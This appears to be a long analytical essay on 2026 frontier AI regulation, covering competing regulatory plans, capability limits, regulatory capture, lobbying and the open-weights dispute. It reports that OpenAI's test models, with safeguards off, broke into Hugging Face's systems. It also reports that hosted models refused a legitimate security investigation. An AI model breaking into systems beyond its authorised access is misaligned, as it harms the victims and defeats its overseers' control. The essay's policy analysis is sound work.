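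This plan seems to have been the closest to what the government was considering. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, other laboratory heads and European officials before he published it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. An incumbent's chief executive clearly had access that a startup founder would not. But officials already had a problem to solve, since they had improvised restrictions on two companies' models within a few weeks.

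### Altman's forum

In the Financial Times on 1 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a US-led international forum that would set standards and give impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. Government representatives and independent experts would sit on it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he cited global aviation rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees civilian nuclear energy.

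The forum would make AI available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Anyone who broke the rules would presumably lose access to the incumbents' products, and this threat is the plan's main means of enforcement. It might work on a country that can't build a frontier model, but much less on Moonshot, which builds its own. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, because it is harder for inspectors to see what a company is training inside a data centre than to examine a nuclear plant.

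OpenAI also published a domestic plan, eight days before Anthropic's framework. The plan provided for independent evaluation, but the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Amodei (FAA) | Hassabis (FINRA) | Altman (IAEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal agency, relying on outside evaluators | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
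| What triggers review | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus high AI revenue or research spending | High scores on benchmarks the body chooses | A country or company seeking access to frontier models and markets |
| Mandatory? | Yes | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | A condition of access |
| What happens after a failure | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on a model already in use | No set penalty at first; later, no access to the American market | Loss of access, with enforcement unsettled |

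### Which startups the plans would spare

All three men say they are aiming at a small class of models. But Anthropic's test depends largely on a company's size, and Hassabis's on how good its model is. If twenty people with little money found a clever method and trained a model as capable as OpenAI's best, Anthropic's framework would exempt them until they earned or spent far more. Hassabis would send their model for testing. He promised to exempt "non-frontier models, say from startups or academia", so a startup would lose its exemption once its model reached the frontier.

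Hassabis's test makes more sense if the purpose is safety, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company. Anthropic's test is easier on competitors, but for the same reason it can miss a dangerous model. Anthropic conceded that the computing power needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then be better. This may already be happening. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of them took less than that to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

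A company that crossed Anthropic's threshold could probably afford to comply. It would already earn half a billion dollars a year from AI or spend a billion on research, and an evaluator and some reports would cost little by comparison. Hassabis's plan could hurt a newcomer more, because a small company would have to meet the same standard as Google.

Hassabis's plan won praise from across the industry. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Musk had reportedly opposed longer government testing that spring, so his approval is slight evidence against the idea that the plan was meant to shut challengers out. But his company, xAI, is big enough to expect a place among the frontier laboratories, so approval from a company of twenty people would be stronger evidence.

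The three plans drew on earlier events rather than the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in only on 21 July. Amodei cited Mythos and ended by describing a "unique window of opportunity" in which policymakers were unusually willing to act. Hassabis called the government's treatment of Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call".

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

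On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, each generation faster than the last.

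Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that critics immediately called it an attempt by incumbents to keep out newer competitors. The signatories proposed no licence, threshold or audit that a smaller company could fail, so the statement itself gives little support to that criticism. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, and he at least was not following the company line, since Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories that same day for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

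The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signatories partly agreed, since they accepted that no company or country would slow down unilaterally, so they wanted verification tools first. They were also asking for little, because a company that supports research into ways of slowing down commits to nothing until somebody proposes using them.

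### OpenAI's promise not to entrench incumbents

In his September essay, Lehane responded directly to the charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that a federal framework should address frontier risks without "weakening competition, entrenching incumbents, or driving innovation overseas". His framework would exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

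Lehane's most interesting argument is that regulation would spread power out. Frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules for managing the risks they create, and he wanted to replace this with democratically accountable standards and independent verification. He has a point about who makes safety decisions, but Sacks is worried about who can sell AI. A law could take safety decisions away from OpenAI and still leave it with fewer competitors.

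One of Lehane's proposals would require companies to notify victims promptly in writing when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security and gains access to its protected systems. This rule would clearly have applied to OpenAI that summer. In July, Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse. Two would help to create a profession of independent AI assessors and auditors. Another would require audits, age checks and parental controls for companion chatbots. The fourth would require companies that supply synthetic DNA, or the machines for making it, to follow federal screening standards. The promise to burden only a handful of laboratories therefore covers frontier safety rules but not everything OpenAI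 supports. The DNA bill puts its costs on a different industry, though screening orders is a sensible way to stop someone from building a pathogen with AI's help.

Until Congress acted, Lehane wanted the frontier laboratories to build voluntary standards, "with or without government support". He said these would complement mandatory rules, not replace them. But whoever writes a working standard first has an advantage when legislators look for a text to adopt. Lehane said he hoped OpenAI's own incident-reporting system would inform federal policy.

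### Limits on capability

By November the leading developers were discussing limits on how capable their models may become, a more drastic measure than tests before release. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on such limits, and that none should cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He proposed perplexity as a common measure.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word fragment that might come next. To calculate the model's *loss*, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next, average these logarithms and reverse the sign. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity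 is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. A seemingly small drop in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what models can do.

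In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki, who admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its progress but thought shared safety measures were too urgent to wait. Mowshowitz also quotes Tenobrus of METR, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but preferred it to measuring computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

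Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with laboratories required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their argument that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if it were far beyond our understanding. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has some grounds for this, because limits that loosen as confidence grows won't restrain developers who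 judge their own confidence. The Rupture Brief noted that Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

One of Kaplan's three objections is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and get rewards for doing well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网科技, reported these figures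 and Kaplan's other two objections. The second is that a company could cheaply change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that if an agreement capped only the first stage, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that stray from what people want. Anthropic had evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

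Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These are better measures of the danger than loss, but harder to define. Even with loss, which is easy to define, nobody can directly compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's numbers, because each company measures it on its own private code.

A ceiling on capability would be an unusual way to entrench the leading developers, because it would stop them first and give everyone behind them time to catch up. They would benefit, though, if passing the ceiling took safeguards that only they could afford, or if they alone chose how to measure capability. A ceiling that competitors agree on privately also comes close to what Sacks called a cartel. Outside verification would help with both problems, and Amodei proposed some in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part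 2*, also on 30 November. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's principles for legislation included testing, audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a "speed limit" on self-improvement.

### What the companies have given up

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wrote that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had caused it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving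 many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new model may help build its successors.

OpenAI has accepted costs too. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman said the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Nolan reported that OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in after the incident. OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype, so it lost no sales by doing this.

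The leading developers argue that a delay at one company gives the public very little extra time, because its competitors keep training. Their main argument for common rules is that a company can lose a lot by delaying even when the public gains little. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore be a real sacrifice, even if a critic dismisses it as a token gesture because of its small public benefit. Still, Anthropic may lose less than the length of the delay suggests, because it will have other products to sell. According to 机器之心, it already had an unreleased model in November that scored well above Fable 5.2, its best public model.

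The delays are decent evidence that the companies believe in the danger, but weaker evidence about what they want from the law. On the day Amodei published his June plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion remained in December, when Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies just wanted to block new competitors.

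Yandle advised looking at the details, and most of the details in Anthropic's framework are not what a bootlegger would ask for. Fines would grow with a company's global revenue. Congress could not displace state laws unless it passed something at least as strong. Erickson faulted Amodei for leaving out product liability, but Anthropic had written in June that following the federal rules should not give a developer immunity under state law. The provision that looks most self-interested would set up channels for the large developers to warn the government and each other about distillation, which cheaper rivals can use to catch up. Hassabis's plan gives small competitors more reason to worry, because the leading laboratories would help design the first tests and the industry would pay most of the costs.

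Companies can also support strict rules more easily in published plans than in their lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, warned in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI, which he said had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

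## The charge that AI companies mostly use their influence to weaken rules

If Bores is right about OpenAI's lobbyists, Sacks is worried about the wrong thing. Sacks expects the leading developers to get rules too strict for anyone else to follow. Many researchers and campaigners expect AI companies to get rules too weak to protect the public, or no rules at all. On this view, publicly calling for regulation can help a company hide its opposition to rules, because a company that has asked for them seems unlikely to oppose them.

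### What policy experts feared in 2024

People who work on AI policy held this view well before the incidents of 2026. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The paper treats a law that lobbyists have gutted at the public's expense as regulatory capture, just as it would a licence that only big companies can afford.

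Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Others feared rules that served some goals, such as innovation, at the expense of others. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted that companies do this. One pointed out that developers' products were not yet commercially successful, so they weren't trying to keep competitors out. This no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic now have large revenues to protect. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a good point about companies that train frontier models from scratch, but not about those that build on someone else's open weights.

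The experts most often named four channels of influence:

- agenda-setting, in 15 of the 17 interviews: steering what policymakers discuss, for example by presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China
- advocacy, in 13: lobbying, private meetings and dinners
- academic capture, in 10: shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing power
- information management, in 9: withholding facts that officials need, or releasing only the flattering ones

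Interviews suit this subject because so much lobbying happens in private. But they record what informed people believe, and a channel that 15 of them mention may simply be easier to notice than donations, which four mentioned. The interviewer also showed people a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models, so the companies didn't get to give their side. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, but were describing a risk at a time when no general-purpose AI rules were in force.

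### A search for capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar behaviour in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation. From these discussions and earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil, they drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
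- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own part of a company they oversee
- market influence, such as a dominant company dictating standards to everyone else
- evasion of the law, by ignoring it, misreading it or moving somewhere laxer
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or exaggerating what AI can do

They applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News around three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, when governments were holding AI summits and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, narrowed them to 683 by searching for words in the headlines, judged 181 of those relevant and sampled 75. Two people labelled each article separately, then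 resolved their disagreements by discussion.

The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles. Influence over debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. About half the articles also contained an argument that the team thought served to justify capture. The most common of these were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15).

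These counts depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, presumably because researchers who worry about capture share stories about lobbying. The labels were also hard to apply. Before they conferred, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The counts also include conduct that may not have affected policy, so a company that hypes its product or complains of unfair treatment adds to the total even if legislators ignore it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, but a tally of news reports can't establish that it is one.

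Their list of arguments may be more useful than their totals. Essentially all of the 11 recurring arguments they found favour fewer, later or looser rules. None is the argument that Sacks attributes to Anthropic, that AI is too dangerous to leave to just anyone. This suggests that companies were mostly arguing against regulation in those years. But annotators who were looking for excuses to avoid regulation could easily have missed a self-serving argument in favour of it. The Reuters sample also ends a year before Mythos.

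### Lobbying on the European AI Act

The best-known example of a company calling for rules in public and resisting them in private is OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 Time magazine reported, using documents from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the Act. In 2022 the company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not in themselves count as "high risk", a label that would have brought demanding obligations. A month before the Time report, Altman had told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Wei and colleagues cite the report as evidence that many companies are much less keen on regulation in private than in public.

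OpenAI could have honestly held both opinions, since GPT-3 was a weak model by 2023 and someone might reasonably want licences for much stronger systems but few duties for GPT-3. Still, the licensing rule was hypothetical, while the rule OpenAI tried to soften was about to become law.

Challengers lobbied against the act too. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had joined the French startup Mistral, pushed for a provision that would have exempted the company. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also described attempts to broaden the exemption for open source and to raise the compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Smaller companies would benefit from both changes at least as much as OpenAI would.

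### Preemption

In the United States, much of the lobbying has been about whether states may regulate AI at all. *What the leaked AI executive order tells us* describes preempting state AI laws as a longstanding goal of the AI industry, and mentions an attempt in Congress to do so through the annual defence bill. Trump then issued an order against state regulation in late 2025. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

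Preemption weakens regulation if Congress removes the state laws and puts little in their place, but a strict federal replacement could protect the public better. A company's support for preemption is therefore hard to judge without knowing what it wants instead. Anthropic wants a federal law at least as strong as the state laws. Meanwhile, both Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying for the state laws they preferred, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

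An incumbent that only wanted to burden smaller rivals would also do better to let states regulate than to seek preemption. A company the size of OpenAI can pay for the lawyers needed to follow fifty different states' laws more easily than a startup, which can't afford them.

### How the 2026 executive order got weaker

Trump's order on AI testing is the clearest example of people in the industry weakening a rule, because the stricter draft became public. That draft, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May, would have set up voluntary testing of companies' most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to him the night before or that morning, and he called off the signing a few hours before it was due, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

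Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose voluntary testing. He then told Trump that the testing would work like a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) links the change to industry complaints about overregulation. A source told Axios that Sacks kept the testing voluntary when some people wanted to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council also pushed for the sentence that rules out mandatory licensing.

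The lobbying may not have been decisive. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", so he might have balked anyway. But the calls came just before he cancelled, and the new text gave the callers much of what they wanted.

This episode doesn't show the leading developers weakening a rule. According to Kahn, Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary testing in the May draft. Musk and Zuckerberg are their challengers, and Sacks is an investor. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that by late June, after the government had restricted Anthropic's models, even executives who had backed Trump's deregulation wanted a formal framework.

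### The rival political funds

AI money also went into the November 2026 midterm elections through two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

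Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Their biggest fight was over Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary for a New York House seat. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

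Leading the Future therefore kept Bores, an author of New York's AI law, out of Congress but did not replace him with an opponent of such laws. It may also have hoped to frighten other legislators. Sledge compares the AI networks to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a huge fund to punish candidates who opposed the rules its donors wanted. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

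After the primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that in competitive races most of the money from the crypto and AI super PACs went to losing candidates. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but they may show only that Republicans did badly, since most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

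The funds are good evidence of what some powerful people in AI want, since Leading the Future openly favours light regulation. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI wants. The summary of Stan (2026), *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the super PACs as backed by OpenAI, but the gifts on record came from the Brockmans personally. Still, Brockman signed OpenAI's November essay on limiting superintelligence after helping to pay for a campaign against an author of a frontier safety law. He might want a few firm limits on the most powerful systems and very little regulation otherwise. A legislator who saw both the essay and the campaign could understandably treat the campaign spending as better evidence of his views.

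The donations are also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

In the Bores race, however, the network Anthropic supported spent nearly twice as much as the one that wanted light regulation. Carney or Erickson might see this as an incumbent buying the rules it wants, but Anthropic wasn't paying to weaken rules, whatever its motive.

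### Whether both charges can be true

A company can weaken rules and use them to shut out rivals at the same time, because even a weak rule gives it an advantage if the rule costs competitors more. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to match what it already does. The company then avoids spending more on compliance, while its competitors have "to be operating at that level."

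Suppose an incumbent already spends $50 million a year on safety testing, and legislators propose a standard that would cost every developer $120 million. The incumbent persuades them to adopt its own $50 million standard instead. Its extra cost falls from $70 million to nothing, but a startup that now spends $5 million must still spend another $45 million. The law is weaker than the one legislators proposed and the startup may go out of business, so Sacks and Bores would both be right about this lobbying.

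A company could also pursue the two aims through separate rules. It might fight a state's audit requirements for its own models while asking the federal government to act against distillation or Chinese open-weights models. Critics have accused OpenAI of something close to this.

The charges do conflict when a company defeats a rule outright, because the rule then can't burden competitors. The clause against licensing in Trump's order spared newcomers as well as OpenAI. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm funds startups, have an obvious reason to want light rules for everyone.

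Developers' efforts to weaken rules are much better documented than efforts to seek high entry costs. Anyone can compare the May and June versions of Trump's order, and reporters have named the people who called him. Campaign finance records show who funded Leading the Future, and the Commission's documents show what OpenAI asked for in Europe. The evidence that developers have sought high entry costs consists mostly of motives and forecasts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades. This concession is somewhat more credible because the paper opposes a central AI regulator, and a history of such lobbying would have supported its argument. The paper also says, however, that large technology firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage.

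Part of the difference may be that weakening a rule is easier to detect than shaping it to hurt a competitor. Anyone can see that a rule has been weakened when a 90-day wait is cut to 30, but a threshold that happens to catch one competitor can look like an ordinary technical choice. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, weakening a rule also counts as capture only if the stronger version would have served the public better, and a 90-day wait might have delayed useful models for little gain in safety.

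People outside the three leading companies, such as Musk, Zuckerberg, Sacks and Andreessen, are also responsible for most of the documented weakening of rules. OpenAI has a mixed record. It supported the May draft of Trump's order, but it tried to soften the European act, and Bores accuses it of fighting audits in several states. Anthropic has mostly used its money and published proposals to support stronger rules. There is too little evidence about Google DeepMind's lobbying to judge whether it has mostly strengthened or weakened rules.

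## How rivals and open-source advocates resist restrictions

Musk, Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Sacks all dislike heavy rules, and all four have also supported open-weights models, Sacks in public statements and the others through companies that signed an industry letter in July 2026. Open models are a more popular cause than low compliance costs because many people with no stake in an AI company also want them, including university researchers and the security staff of companies under attack.

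### The case for open models

Microsoft's jointly signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first argues that open weights promote competition. When anyone can download a strong model, many companies can adapt it and sell services built on it. A startup doesn't have to train its own model or pay a frontier laboratory for every task.

Open models are much cheaper than closed ones. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, cites research estimating that a switch from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion that year. The saving would be that large only if open models did the same work equally well, and a16z invests in companies that would benefit from the switch. But customers seem to be switching. AKE Group (2026), a risk consultancy, reported that Chinese models, most of them open, had overtaken American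 ones in the weekly volume of text they process.

The signatories also want customers to have more control. A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to worry that the supplier will raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. In June, for example, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. That same month, Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* complained that Anthropic had reduced its best model's abilities when customers used it to improve somebody else's model, and called open models the only counterweight.

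Researchers resist restrictions because they rely on open models for their experiments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Researchers can examine an open model's internals, retrain it and repeat an experiment on the same version. They can do much less with a closed model, which its developer may update or retire mid-study.

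The safety argument is the most disputed. The signatories admit that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models provide them. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in three days before the letter's date, so the signatories could point to a recent failure by a closed laboratory and to an open model that had helped the victim.

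### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The intruder then stole credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion.

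After the intrusion, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to work out what the intruder had touched. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weights model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

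This is good evidence for open models, but closed developers could match one of the two benefits that Hugging Face described, which was that GLM-5.2 did not refuse. They could verify their customers and relax the safeguards for real security teams, as Anthropic already did for the limited group that could use Mythos 5. The other benefit was that the stolen credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's machines. No closed developer can offer this through its ordinary service, because customers have to send it their data.

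Even the first fix has a drawback, because the developer would decide who counts as a defender. A large bank would probably qualify, but a small company attacked at the weekend might not get an answer before Monday. Open models don't fully solve the small company's problem either, because a model like GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware. In the comments under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would do for people without that hardware, and another replied that four small workstations could run GLM-5.2.

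Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, also asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and to release the details of the hack for others to study.

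### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put the model within one generation of the leading American models. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open model, according to GZERO Media. Within three days so many people had signed up that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions.

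Officials in Washington were soon discussing restrictions. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that they had considered procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from their technology unless the government granted a licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* mentions a possible executive order aimed at open models. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its closed models had broken into Hugging Face, and Bessent discussed sanctions against the makers of Chinese models on television the same day.

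The letter appeared on 24 July. The first signatories were Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and about two dozen companies, including Microsoft and Meta. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a little later, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by 2 August. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, whereas Masnick credits Nvidia. The later signatories included Hugging Face and Modal, both victims of OpenAI's models that month.

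Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. OpenAI had been sending mixed messages. Days earlier it had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models, and Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", and the company has its own open model.

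OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter. It defends distillation as an ordinary technique but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, so a company could sign it and keep accusing Moonshot of theft. The loose wording helps explain how 235 companies could agree, but it also means their agreement settles few questions about what the law should be.

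On Monday 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founders included SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. They wanted regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Nvidia cited defenders' trouble when they can't run advanced AI on their own machines, which was Hugging Face's complaint. Nvidia also wrote that the world needs both open and closed models.

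A competitor's product set off this dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* attributes the letter to the shock of K3, and discussion in Washington was about China and theft. That month's accident came from a closed laboratory, so at most it supported a new rule on how such laboratories test their models. July 2026 is therefore a poor example of incumbents using an incident to restrict open weights.

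The break-in still raises a concern about open models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its test, and Lawfare points to research from May 2026 showing that people can strip the safeguards from an open model quickly and easily. Once open models are as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, anyone could recreate the conditions of OpenAI's test on purpose. A stronger open model could help many more attackers, even though the openness of GLM-5.2 helped a defender in July.

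### Anthropic's reply

By then Anthropic was the only one of the three incumbents that hadn't signed. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the company had made much the same case in June, when Washington restricted the company's own model. Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

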